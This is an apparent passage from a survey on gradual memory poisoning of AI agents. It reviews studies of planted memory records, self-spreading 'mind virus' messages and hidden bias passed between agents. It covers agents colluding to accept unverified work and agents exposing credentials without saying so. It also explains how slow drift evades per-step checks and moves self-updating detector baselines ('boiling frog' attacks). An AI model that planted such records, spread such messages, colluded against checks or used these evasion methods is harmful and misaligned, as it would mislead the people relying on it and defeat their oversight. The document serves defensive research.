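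The study's evidence from outside the laboratory has a similar problem. Its discussion section describes 31 organisations as trapped in the cycle of retraining, but elsewhere it says the 31 companies Microsoft identified were the ones poisoning assistants' memories.

The study does support the narrower conclusion that a single document written in the style of a policy can change what several small models do across many sessions, and that some common filters will not detect it. The document takes effect some time after it is planted, and the effect may then grow.

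### Sets of false records

An attacker can also store several false records instead of one. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) built a memory of 110 records of past tasks. Ten records recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a data check, and described them as proven successes. The attacker planted these ten through a document containing code that the agent ran. Across 12 ordinary test queries, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 were poisoned. That is 47.9% of the results, about five times the poisoned records' 9.1% share of the memory.

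One reason is that the agent searched by both wording and meaning, and a record needed to do well in only one of those searches. The competition was also artificial, because Srivastava and He wrote the 100 ordinary records and the test queries as well as the poisoned records. Their reported results count retrievals, not how often the agent, which ran on the older model GPT-4o, took the shortcuts. Each poisoned record carried its own bad advice and could mislead the agent without the others, so *MemoryGraft* is a batch of separate planted records that take effect later.

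*MemIncept* comes closer to gradual poisoning. Its attacker sends an agent a set of ordinary-looking queries, and the agent saves the resulting records. An automated search refines the set so that the records together lead the agent to the attacker's outcome and each one resembles the questions a victim is likely to ask. The paper reports that such sets clearly outperformed single-record attacks, did about as well as openly malicious ones, and were hard for both automated filters and people to flag.

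Such a set has a weakness that copies of one claim do not share. Suppose a search returns each of four records with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. If the records are copies and one is enough, the attack reaches the agent in 99.8% of cases:

$1 - (1 - 0.8)^4 \approx 0.998$

If the agent must see all four, the rate is only 41.0%:

$0.8^4 \approx 0.410$

The second figure is probably too low, because real records on one subject would tend to appear together, but it shows why *MemIncept* has to optimise for retrieval as well as persuasion.

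*MemIncept* fits most of the definition of gradual poisoning because it uses many plausible entries for a combined effect. The definition also requires that each entry would fail alone, and outperforming single-record attacks does not prove this. The method depends on the combination of entries rather than their timing, so an attacker could send them all in one afternoon.

### When agents rewrite the entry themselves

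One planted entry can turn into several without further work by the attacker. Yang and colleagues call it persistence when a search returns an entry from the session in which the attacker planted the instruction, and propagation when the search returns a later entry that also carries the instruction.

Before the researchers refined the instruction, 18% (Graphiti) to 40% (A-MEM) of the retrievals that contained it included a later copy. Afterwards, 37% to 63% did. Most retrievals that included a later copy also included the original. Searches that returned only later copies were less common, at no more than 18% in any system.

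Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries may make the instruction look like an established practice, so the agent follows it more readily. Compliance could equally be producing the entries, because an agent that obeys more often also leaves more records of having obeyed. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to delete the later copies in some runs and see whether the agent complied less often.

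In series of up to 60 tasks, the share of tasks affected fell as tasks got further from the planting session in four of the five systems, despite copying. In the fifth, Letta, it stayed at around 15%, probably because Letta shows the agent its core notes in every task, whatever the subject.

*MemoryDojo* studies one agent's memory, so that agent writes all the copies. In the imaginary firm's log, the data agent might save the original claim, the analyst agent might add a view based on it, and the trading agent might record the resulting order. A later search could return all three entries under different agents' names, making one claim appear to have three independent sources.

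## How a shift spreads from one agent to others

A false view can spread between agents in three ways. An agent can copy a message onward, as when the data agent at the imaginary firm repeats a supplier's claim to the analyst agent, which repeats it to the trading agent. Several agents can read the same entry in a common store without any of them repeating it. An agent can also conform, adopting a view because most of the others already hold it. Spread by copying depends on how many new readers each message reaches, spread through a common store depends on how many agents search it, and spread by conformity depends on how many agents have already adopted the view.

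### When one message leads to others

For copying, let $R$ be the average number of new messages that one message leads to:

$R = \text{readers per message} \times \text{chance of adopting} \times \text{chance of passing on}$

With 5 readers, a 0.5 chance that a reader adopts the claim and a 0.3 chance that an adopter passes it on, $R$ is 0.75. The claim eventually dies out, but the expected total, including the original, is four messages:

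$1 + 0.75 + 0.75^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.75} = 4$

Those four messages would convince about ten agents, as long as no agent reads two of them.

With 8 readers, $R$ is 1.2, so the expected number of new messages grows by 20% each round. Even so, if the readers respond independently, about 65% of such claims die out by chance, mostly within a few rounds. Growth also slows as fewer agents are left to convince. If agents that already hold the claim do not repeat it when they read it again, $R$ drops below 1 once more than a sixth of the agents have adopted it.

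This model does not describe spread through a common store. If 40 agents search the research log and half of them adopt what they find, one entry convinces 20 agents, even if none passes it on and $R$ is zero. Copies that agents write back reach no new readers, because the same 40 agents search the log, but the copies can make the claim easier to retrieve and seem better supported. Cleanup is simpler if no agent has written the claim back, because deleting the one entry removes it for everyone, whereas a claim that spread by copying may be in dozens of private memories.

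Private memories can also have a common source. If two agents save a link to a document that an outsider can edit, the outsider can change what both read without writing to either memory. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a setting where such problems could arise. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to break six agents that had email accounts and shared chat channels and could edit their own memory files. The paper reports that unsafe practices spread between agents. The study was designed to show which failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do.

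### Messages that persuade agents to copy them

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested the copying route directly. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that, once adopted, leads an agent to pass it on. To create mind viruses, they had a language model revise a pool of candidate messages over several generations and kept the ones that spread best.

In the first setting, six agents worked on a coding project for 30 turns each. One agent's system prompt contained an ideology and an instruction to spread it, and that agent could only send direct messages. Another agent counted as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the ideology at the end. A message about AI dominance over humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas, such as devotion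 to whales, generally spread more easily.

Adoption was low when the infected agent could contact only one other agent, which then had to pass the shift on to the rest. Much of the spread in the fully connected team therefore came directly from the first agent rather than through intermediaries.

The second setting measured how the message spread along a chain of agents. Two agents exchanged messages for ten turns each, and the software then wiped their conversations but kept their files. Each newly infected agent then met a fresh one. If $p$ is the chance that a meeting produces a new agent able to spread the message, the number of infected agents grows when each meets more than $1/p$ others. This is the condition $R > 1$, with $p$ covering both adopting the message and passing it on.

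Some of the messages in this setting asked for an action, such as running an unknown installation script. Most infected agents saved the message in a file called SOUL.md, which the software loads into the system prompt at the start of every session. Those agents infected the next agent in 55% of meetings, so about two meetings each would be enough for the infection to grow. Agents that saved the message in another file succeeded in only 17% of meetings and would need about six each. They mostly failed because they never tried to pass the message on. As with the memory systems Hermes and Letta, material that the software loads for every task has more influence than material an agent has to look up.

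A message can keep spreading while its meaning changes. Papadopoulos and colleagues followed ideological messages for up to ten hops and found that agents reworded them and blended them with their own standing instructions. One message began as an argument for American dominance and ended as a remark about the agents' dependence on Linux and a common type of processor. The infection rate did not fall, even though the attacker's idea was lost. Messages with instructions to copy them exactly kept their content better, but would be easier for a duplicate filter to catch.

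### How far a warning helps

The most effective countermeasure in *Mind Viruses* was a short paragraph in the target agent's SOUL.md that warned about self-spreading ideas. It stopped nearly all infections in the chain setting and still worked when the researchers evolved new messages against it. Warned agents sometimes persuaded the infected agent to remove the message from its files.

Other conditions also reduced the spread. Agents with work to do often forgot to pass the message on, and agents that believed they were on a social network trusted the message less. On a simulated social network, where unrelated posts diluted the message, the researchers got moderate spread only with the help of conventional malware. They also examined activity on Moltbook, a real social network for agents, and found several attempts but no sign of a very successful one.

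In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) writes that this study by Papadopoulos and colleagues found the risks "currently easy to mitigate". That is a fair summary of their results, and they themselves call the threat real but limited. Anderson adds in a footnote that the result may be partly due to the difficulty of simulating the ideas that would spread in real groups of agents.

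The warning is less useful against gradual poisoning because it alerts an agent to messages containing instructions to spread them, and a slanted sales figure contains no such instruction. Each run also started from one infected agent with one prepared message, so the study tested single self-copying messages and gives no direct evidence about slow campaigns.

Reminders in the system prompt do not always help either. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that agents acquired anti-social traits after playing competitive games, especially against malicious opponents, and that repeating the system prompt often made this worse. This is compatible with the earlier result because the repeated prompt did not specifically warn agents about their opponents.

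### Influence that survives a summary

Agents often pass on a summary instead of the original message, which can look harmless but still affect the agent that reads it. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) simulated 200 matched pairs of political discussions on gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In each pair, the first agent to reply was hostile in one discussion and constructive in the other, while the later agents had the same neutral instructions in both. A classifier scored each message for toxicity from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5.

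In the main test, each later agent saw the previous message and a running summary of the discussion. All the summaries passed the toxicity check, but the messages agents wrote after reading them scored 0.141 on average when the first agent was hostile and 0.001 when it was constructive, a gap of 0.140. Some of this gap came from the previous message, since it shrank to 0.097 when agents saw only the summary.

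Even 0.097 may be too high. In the summary-only test, the average toxicity of all later messages rose by just 0.012. Every summary had passed the check, so the measures behind these two figures should cover much the same messages and give similar results, as they did in the main test (0.140 and 0.168). The gap also varied between models, and was only 0.015 on Llama 3.1 8B, another small model from 2024.

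When the software cleaned hostile messages before summarising them, the gap fell from 0.140 to less than 0.001. When it rewrote only finished summaries that scored above the threshold, a gap of 0.086 remained. A firm that screens for hostile language would therefore do better to check a supplier's article before the data agent condenses it than to check the resulting note.

Wang and colleagues also compared one hostile reply with several from the same agent, this time with the full discussion visible. The table shows how much the average toxicity of the other agents' messages rose.

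| Shape of the discussion | One hostile reply | Several hostile replies |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.107 | 0.225 |
| Tree with links between branches | 0.034 | 0.155 |
| Wide, shallow tree | 0.025 | 0.060 |

Several replies had two to five times the effect of one, although the margins of error overlap for the first and third shapes. This is evidence that the effects of exposure add up within a discussion. But each reply was openly hostile and one was enough to have an effect, so this isn't gradual poisoning.

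### Bias without a visible message

In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tried to spread a preference without mentioning it in any message. They used arbitrary associations inside a model. In their main example, a model instructed to favour the number 613 becomes more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. They tested all 1,000 three-digit numbers and selected those with the strongest effects.

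They then arranged six agents in a chain. The first had instructions to favour a chosen number and spread that preference, and each agent talked only to the next. The researchers ran 20 conversations per number, discarded the few that named the animal associated with it, and asked each agent 200 times for its favourite animal. For lions on Qwen2.5 7B, every agent chose the animal more often than before the conversation, and the effect weakened with each step away from the first agent. Conversations about randomly chosen numbers also raised the rate, so the number's hidden association with the animal explains only part of the increase.

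In a second experiment, the researchers used numbers that made a model less truthful on questions about common misconceptions, and they report that this could make downstream agents less truthful too. Anderson considers this kind of spread much harder to filter than an openly persuasive message. But the models were small and date from 2024, and an association found in one model may not exist in another, so a team that used several models could stop the spread. As in *Mind Viruses*, the attack started from one compromised agent and was not a slow campaign.

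### Tipping points

Conformity can produce a sudden change after a period with no visible effect. Suppose ten agents rate a company, and an attacker controls one of them. Each of the nine honest agents changes its rating once a certain number of other agents disagree with it. If that number is 1 for the first agent, 2 for the second, and so on up to 9, the attacker's agent changes the first honest agent, those two change the next, and eventually all nine change. If the most easily swayed agent needs two others to disagree with it, nobody changes. An attacker who took over agents one at a time could therefore see no effect until the second takeover, after which all the remaining agents would change their ratings.

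*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports the main experiment on such reversals. Its agents played a naming game in which they met in pairs, and each used its memory of earlier rounds to try to choose the same name as its partner. After a common name emerged, the study tested whether a committed minority that always used a different name could overturn it. Theoretical models put the share needed at 10% to 40% of a population, although some observations of human groups suggest as little as 0.3% can be enough.

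The experiment supports the idea that committed minorities can overturn a convention among language models, but the preprint dates from October 2024, so its models are at least two years old. A naming convention is also easy to change, because any name is as good as another if everyone uses it, which gives an agent a sound reason to follow the others. That reason doesn't apply to a claim about a company's sales, which can be false however many agents repeat it.

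### Repeated false claims in a group

*Believed but Not Said* (2026) tested agents on questions with a correct answer. Ten agents discussed each question for 16 rounds, and up to three of them argued for the same false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked each honest agent for its answer. With no attacker, 0.6% of the honest agents ended on the false answer. One attacker raised this to 44.8% and three raised it to 60.5%, so the first attacker had far more effect than the next two combined.

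The false answer started with one agent in ten, so the first agents to adopt it cannot have been following a majority. The attacker's arguments must have convinced them, and the growing number of agents who agreed may then have swayed others. Repetition probably helped. In the MIMPA tests, a compromised agent that made one direct claim succeeded much less often, though those tests used different models and questions.

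The honest agents held the false answer in private far more often than they endorsed it in public. At the imaginary firm, someone who read only the agents' messages could therefore underestimate how far their views had moved. This experiment is a sustained campaign within one discussion, but it does not meet the definition of gradual poisoning because the attackers stated the false answer openly throughout.

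A shift can also spread through a group immediately. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), each agent saw only part of the evidence about a story and had to rely on the others for the rest. When one agent lied, the share of runs in which most agents reached the truth fell from 72.5% to 14.2%. About 85% of that drop appeared when the agents first exchanged their accounts, and later rounds of discussion added little. Some agents became unsure instead of believing the lie.

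An agent that adopts a false claim may be giving it the same weight it would give any answer from another agent. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents running on Llama 3.3 70B adopted misinformation in 22% to 32% of cases across three tests, and ordinary answers from other agents in 39% to 50%. The difference was clear on only one test, and the samples of ordinary answers seem to have been small. Still, the results give no sign that agents adopt false claims more readily than ordinary answers. A study that reports only how often agents adopt misinformation may be measuring how readily they adopt other agents' answers in general.

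The clearest example outside the laboratory of agents following one another came in 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation and shared methods on an improvised message board. No attacker had planted false claims. Anderson reports that one agent, in its reasoning, cited its peers' attacks as grounds to continue. He also cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have used it to justify behaviour that had begun without it. The case is a poor guide to ordinary deployments because OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the evaluation and used models with weaker refusals.

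### Habits that outlast their cause

A change in agents' behaviour may persist after its cause is removed. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that checked each other's programming work. A rule let an agent accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete record, which was always too large for their message channel. A reward favoured acceptance, and the pairs learned to break the rule. Nobody attacked the agents, so the study is evidence about how long a learned habit lasts, not about poisoning.

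Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted unverified work in two episodes, collecting 15 histories for each of three models. He then resumed these histories under different conditions, for 1,325 runs in total. After a notice that the reward had ended, both agents still accepted unverified work in 56% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 97% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

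In another set of runs, the reward stopped without notice and the software removed part of both agents' memories. The table shows how often both agents still accepted.

| What the software removed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Past messages between the agents | 0% | 100% | 45% |
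| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6-Luna depended on the record of past messages and, to a lesser extent, on the reasons that came with earlier verdicts. Without those reasons, its rate fell to 26%. DeepSeek's habit persisted when any one part was removed. No single type of record sustained the behaviour in all three models, so a partial clean-up that works for one model could fail for another. In a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna, the habit lasted only while rewarded episodes remained in memory, which suggests that letting old entries expire could help.

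Conversation alone did not spread the habit of accepting unverified work. Cahyono replaced one agent with a newcomer that had no memory. With the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, while the remaining agent still did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model.

The habit returned while the reward continued. With GPT-6-Luna, it developed within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs that paired an experienced agent with a new one, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two new agents. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs developed the habit every time, with or without an experienced agent. Using newcomers that ran on a different model did not prevent the habit.

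Removing the original obstacle was more effective. After being told that the channel could carry complete records, the experienced agents accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. They kept their memories, but they could now check the work.

The newcomers in these tests had no access to the old history, whereas a new trading agent at the imaginary firm would search the same research log as its predecessor and find the old agent's records there. GPT-6-Luna's dependence on past messages suggests that an agent might pick up a habit from such records without ever meeting the agent that formed it, but Cahyono did not test this.

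## Detecting a slow shift over time

In gradual poisoning, no single entry reveals the campaign, so a detector has to monitor the agents' behaviour. It repeatedly measures some quantity, compares each reading with a baseline of normal behaviour, and raises an alarm if the two differ by too much.

### What to measure

The simplest approach is to ask the same probe questions at regular intervals. The imaginary investment firm could have its analyst agent score the same twenty companies every Friday. The score is more useful than the resulting decision because it can reveal a shift sooner. In the earlier example of ten flattering items, the company's score moved after the first item, but a record of purchases would have shown no change until the tenth.

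Probes can miss a change when an agent's actions shift more than its stated answers, as GPT-5's did in a research task set by Geng and colleagues. They can also miss changes on subjects they don't cover. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, planted memories seldom affected conversations on unrelated topics, so twenty questions about retailers would probably miss a campaign about a shipping company.

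Counting actions avoids the first problem but requires a lot of data. If the trading agent normally buys in 10% of its decisions and a campaign raises this to 12%, the firm needs about 900 decisions before the difference reaches two standard errors. The order of actions can be more revealing than their number. Leong (2026) reports in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* that, in agents whose memory searches appear as tool calls, a successful attack required the agent to look up a stored fact before sending an email. This sequence can help detect planted entries that redirect an agent's actions, but a trading agent that has come to overrate a retailer would still follow its usual steps.

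The firm could also compare whole distributions of answers. If $q_i$ is the baseline probability of answer $i$ and $p_i$ is the new one, the KL divergence between them is:

$D = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$

Suppose the probability of "buy" rises from 30% to 35%. Any one answer will probably be the same as before, but the distribution has moved. To detect the shift, the firm needs access to the model's probabilities or must repeat the question many times. Even 200 repetitions leave a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, so a 5-point rise could still be chance. A fall from 30% to 25% also gives almost the same divergence as the rise, so the firm would still have to look at the answers to tell which way the probability moved.

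### Probing copies of the memory

Comparing an agent's behaviour in March with its behaviour in January can mislead, because the work may have changed too. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant with memory on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, covering the 20 months before August 2001. Enron was heading for collapse, and the emails became more frequent and more sensitive. The assistant's total of unsafe replies, such as leaks of private information, kept rising, but so did the total for an assistant without memory, so the rise could not be attributed to memory.

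The researchers' trigger-probe protocol keeps the requests fixed and varies only the memory. They reset the agent, replayed the first 200 interactions and froze a copy of its memory. They sent 40 fixed requests to the agent using that copy, saving nothing from the exchange, and repeated the process after 400 interactions, 600 and so on. If they had saved the exchanges, each round of requests would have become part of the memory that the next round measured.

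Each request also went to the same model with no memory. A violation counted as caused by memory only if:

- an automated judge rated the reply with memory as unsafe;
- the judge rated the reply without memory as safe;
- the unsafe content could be matched to something the agent had retrieved.

The third condition matters because a model's replies vary. If a model gave unsafe replies 10% of the time with or without memory, 9% of the pairs would meet the first two conditions by chance.

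The researchers tested eight memory designs in a simulated medical practice, a simulated university registry and the Enron mailboxes. Nobody attacked the agents, so the results cover ordinary accumulation, not delayed plants or slow campaigns. In the two simulations, designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30% to 50% as the memory grew. A design that favoured recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Rates in the Enron mailboxes were lower, but the pattern was similar.

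These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the 40 requests came from a pool that had already caused problems in a pilot run. Randomly chosen requests produced lower rates with the same upward trend. With 40 requests, a rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, but comparisons between copies are more precise because the copies received the same requests.

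Al-Tawaha and colleagues then shuffled the interactions before replaying them. The upward trend mostly persisted, even when the order was completely random, although one design that stores memories in a tree became much safer. The accumulated content seems to have mattered more than its order. If the same holds for deliberate poisoning, a detector that measures the combined effect of entries will be more useful than one that looks for a telltale sequence.

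A further test used agents that keep their memory in plain files on a developer's computer. The researchers put fake credentials in separate configuration and credential files that the agents could read, then gave the agents 20 routine jobs with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless history in memory. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the share of jobs in which an agent exposed a credential rose with the amount of history. For GPT-5.4, it reached 10% (two jobs) on OpenClaw and 30% (six jobs) on a platform called SecLaw. No agent remarked that its actions were unsafe, so a firm could not have relied on the agents to report the problem.

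The researchers also built a monitor that examines the retrieved text before the agent replies. It caught 97.0% of the memory-caused violations in the medical tasks and 98.4% in the university tasks, but judging from its other scores, about half of its alarms were false in the medical tasks and about 60% in the university tasks. The monitor looks for mismatches, such as one patient's details appearing in response to a question about another. A slanted note about the right company would match the request, so the monitor could miss it.

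To use the protocol, the imaginary firm could save a copy of its research log every Friday and ask the analyst agent the same questions twice, once with that copy and once with an empty log. The right answers to questions about real companies change over time, so the firm could also ask about an invented company with fixed accounts. If that company's score rises over several months, something in the log has changed how the agent judges companies in general. The firm would still need questions about real companies, because a campaign about one real retailer might not change the invented company's score.

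### Why a check on each reading misses a small shift

A common rule raises an alarm when a reading lies more than $3\sigma$ from the baseline, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of normal readings. This three-sigma check gives a false alarm about once every 370 readings if the readings follow a normal distribution.

The biased supplier in the earlier example added 1 point to sales growth estimates whose standard deviation was 5 points, a shift of $0.2\sigma$. With that bias, an alarm sounds on average once every 308 readings. Nobody at the firm could tell this from the normal rate of false alarms. The check tests each reading separately, so the hundredth slightly high reading counts no more than the first.

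Checks on an agent's text or actions have a similar limit when they judge one step at a time. All four safety classifiers that Ahad and colleagues tested missed most of the policy-style attacks. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari, 2026) includes 5,536 records of agents that followed an injected instruction, along with several thousand in which there was no attack or the attack failed. A simple classifier that used surface features of each record found 55.4% of the attacks overall, but 23.1% of those in which the agent acted on the instruction only after a delay and 8.2% of those in which the instruction took over only part of the task. All of these were single injections, and one open model generated the records. A slow campaign would leave even less evidence in any one record.

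A computer scientist at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary studied slow attacks more directly. They analysed 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory, each spread over several steps. The attacks were of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoors that wait for a trigger, and slow drift. Evaluations that checked only individual steps could miss slow-drift and backdoor attacks until their effects appeared in later interactions. The Regina researcher described the study on the South African technology site Stuff.

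This is the closest thing to a direct test of step-by-step checks against slow campaigns, but the account doesn't report how often the attacks evaded the checks. It also doesn't say whether each step in a slow-drift attack would have been harmless without the others, as the definition of gradual poisoning requires. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), says the study appeared in *IEEE Access* and points out that constructed attacks cannot show how common such attacks are in practice.

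In some of these simulated attacks, the agent's behaviour looked worse at one stage and better at the next before the attack took effect. A reviewer who saw a worrying reading followed by a normal one might reasonably stop investigating.

### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative sum test keeps a running total, so small deviations in the same direction can add up to an alarm. Let $x_t$ be the reading at time $t$ and $\mu_0$ the baseline average. Starting from $S_0 = 0$, the test calculates:

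$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu_0 - k)$

The test raises an alarm when the running total $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. It subtracts the allowance $k$ from every reading, so ordinary variation tends to pull the total back to zero. Operators usually set $k$ to half the shift they most want to catch. A second total, with the sign of $x_t - \mu_0$ reversed, detects falls, and a test that uses both totals is two-sided. From here on, all quantities are in units of $\sigma$.

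A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, works through 15 simulated readings whose average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. No reading is far enough from the baseline to trigger a three-sigma check, but a cumulative sum with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ raises an alarm at the twelfth reading, the fifth after the change.

The table shows how many readings each method needs on average. The figures are from the same chapter, except for those at a quarter of a standard deviation, which come from *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide by the statistical software maker JMP.

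| Lasting shift in the average | Three-sigma check | Two-sided cumulative sum, $k = 0.5$, $h = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 standard deviations | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum detects a shift of half a standard deviation about four times as fast as the simple check, with fewer false alarms. The simple check is slightly faster for large, sudden shifts. According to the textbook, operators often run both.

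The gain against the biased supplier is smaller than the table might suggest. By a standard approximation, the test with these settings would take about 190 trading days to detect a shift of $0.2\sigma$. The firm could tune the test to that shift by setting $k$ to 0.1 and raising $h$ to about 14.5, which would cut the average delay to about 108 days at the same false alarm rate. The analyst agent's average of the same figures reached two standard errors after 100 days, and the trading agent placed its order at about that time. A test that uses the same noisy figures is unlikely to detect the shift much earlier.

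Probes have an advantage here because the firm can repeat them. If the analyst agent's answers vary at random, the average of 25 answers has a fifth of the standard deviation of one answer. A shift of $0.2\sigma$ in single answers is therefore one standard deviation of the average, for which the table gives an average delay of about ten rounds. Repetition reduces only the randomness in the model's replies, not any week-to-week variation caused by honest notes entering the log.

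The standard tables assume a sudden shift that then stays constant, whereas a campaign usually builds up. Return to the ten flattering items, which raised a company's score from 50 to the buying threshold of 70, and suppose that the score normally varies with a standard deviation of 8 points, so each two-point item adds $0.25\sigma$. Leaving out random variation, the cumulative sum with $k = 0.5$ develops as follows:

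| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 52 | 54 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Cumulative sum | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 5.25 |

The alarm comes at the eighth item, two before the purchase. The three-sigma check triggers only above a score of 74, so it would miss the campaign entirely. The two-item margin is thin, and random variation could bring either the alarm or the purchase forward. The software package described in Knoth (2024), *Statistical Process Control*, can calculate average delays for a steady drift, so a firm could choose its settings for that pattern.

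The tables behind these delays also treat readings as independent and the normal average as known exactly, assumptions that fit language-model agents poorly. An agent that reads its own earlier views will tend to repeat them, so one odd reading may lead to several more. The total then climbs without any attack, and false alarms will occur more often than once in 465 readings. A firm could estimate the real false-alarm rate by running the test on several months of records it has good reason to trust.

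An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. The last time the total stood at zero gives only a rough date for the start of the shift. In the textbook example, the total had been above zero since the second reading, but the shift began at the eighth. To find the entries responsible, *DriftGuard* (2026) estimates how much each retrieved memory contributed to a change.

### A baseline that updates itself

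All of these calculations use a fixed baseline. Many detectors update theirs instead, so that they can follow legitimate changes. A common method moves the baseline $m_t$ a fraction $a$ of the way towards each new reading:

$m_{t+1} = m_t + a(x_t - m_t)$

Suppose an attacker shifts the agent's behaviour by a constant amount $r$ at every step. The detector sees only the gap between behaviour and baseline, $g_t = x_t - m_t$. Each step widens the gap by $r$, while the update closes a fraction $a$ of it:

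$g_{t+1} = (1 - a)g_t + r$

The gap stops growing when these two effects cancel out, which happens at $g = r/a$. With $a = 0.1$ and $r = 0.25\sigma$, it levels off at $2.5\sigma$:

| Step | How far behaviour has moved | How far the baseline has moved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5σ | 0.9σ | 1.6σ |
| 20 | 5σ | 2.8σ | 2.2σ |
| 50 | 12.5σ | 10.0σ | 2.5σ |
| 100 | 25σ | 22.5σ | 2.5σ |

After 100 steps, the agent's behaviour is 25 standard deviations from where it started, but its gap from the baseline has never reached the three-sigma limit because the attacker has moved the baseline almost as far.

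This calculation also leaves out random variation. With a true gap of $2.5\sigma$, random variation would push almost a third of individual readings over the limit, so a careful attacker would go more slowly. At $r = 0.05\sigma$, the gap settles at $0.5\sigma$ and alarms are only a little more than twice as frequent as normal. Behaviour still moves $25\sigma$, but it takes 500 steps.

A cumulative sum helps less than it would with a fixed baseline. It would detect a constant gap of half a standard deviation after about 38 readings, but the attacker can cut $r$ to $0.02\sigma$, which reduces the gap to $0.2\sigma$ and raises the average delay to about 190 readings. Any test is unlikely to catch a slow enough ramp soon, and the updating baseline doesn't limit how far that ramp can eventually go.

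Network security researchers studied this problem long before language-model agents existed. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) examined a detector that learned a network's normal traffic pattern and flagged departures from it. An attacker who added misleading traffic while the detector was learning could hide a later attack. In the version known as the "boiling frog" attack, the attacker increases this traffic a little with each retraining. The name comes from the story of a frog that doesn't notice the water around it slowly heating.

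Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far such an attacker can move a detector's baseline. Their detector uses the average of past data as its baseline and accepts anything within a fixed distance of it. The attacker can add data but cannot change existing data, and always knows exactly where the baseline is. The attacker's best strategy is to place each new item at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the eventual attack, so that the baseline moves as far as possible.

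Let $n$ be the number of items behind the original baseline, $i$ the number of items the attacker has added, and $D$ the distance the baseline has moved, measured in multiples of the accepted distance. If the detector keeps all its data for ever, then:

$D \leq \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$

With $n = 1{,}000$, moving the baseline by three accepted distances takes about 19,000 items. If the detector instead keeps only a fixed amount of data, the result depends on which item it drops to make room. When each new item replaces an average one, the movement is simply:

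$D = \frac{i}{n}$

The same attack then takes 3,000 items. This second rule is the self-updating baseline from the table with $a = 1/n$. Keeping every item is safer because each new one counts for less and less, but this also means the detector soon stops adapting to real change.

Kloft and Laskov tried the attack on real web traffic with a detector trained on 250 requests. Across 20 kinds of intrusion, the attack never needed more than about 88 poisoned requests, or 35% of the original 250. Some intrusions needed none because the detector already accepted them.

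The attacker gets much less far when most of the data is honest. If a fraction $v$ of new items comes from the attacker and the honest ones stay centred on the original baseline, the expected movement has a ceiling, however long the campaign lasts:

$E(D) \leq \frac{v}{1 - v}$

An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the baseline by at most about 5% of the accepted distance on average. To move it by the full accepted distance, the attacker must supply half the data. This bound holds only while the detector keeps accepting honest items. If the baseline moves far enough, the detector may start to reject them, which raises the attacker's share of the remaining data. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard that stops updates and restores an earlier baseline when false alarms become too frequent. With false alarms limited to 1%, an attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the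 baseline by at most about 6% of the accepted distance on average.

In the imaginary firm, a supplier's share of the readings depends on which data the detector monitors. A supplier that provides one note in twenty has little influence on a baseline built from the whole log. But if that supplier is the firm's only source of sales estimates for a retailer, it provides 100% of those readings, and the limit on how far it can shift their baseline no longer applies.

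Later work by Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), *Can’t Boil This Frog*, examines the robustness of more complex detectors, neural networks that monitor industrial control systems and keep training on new data. Agent defences that learn have a related weakness. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which a defence observes a genuine harmful run and writes itself a rule that blocks it but causes a lasting loss of service.

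### Fixed references and real change

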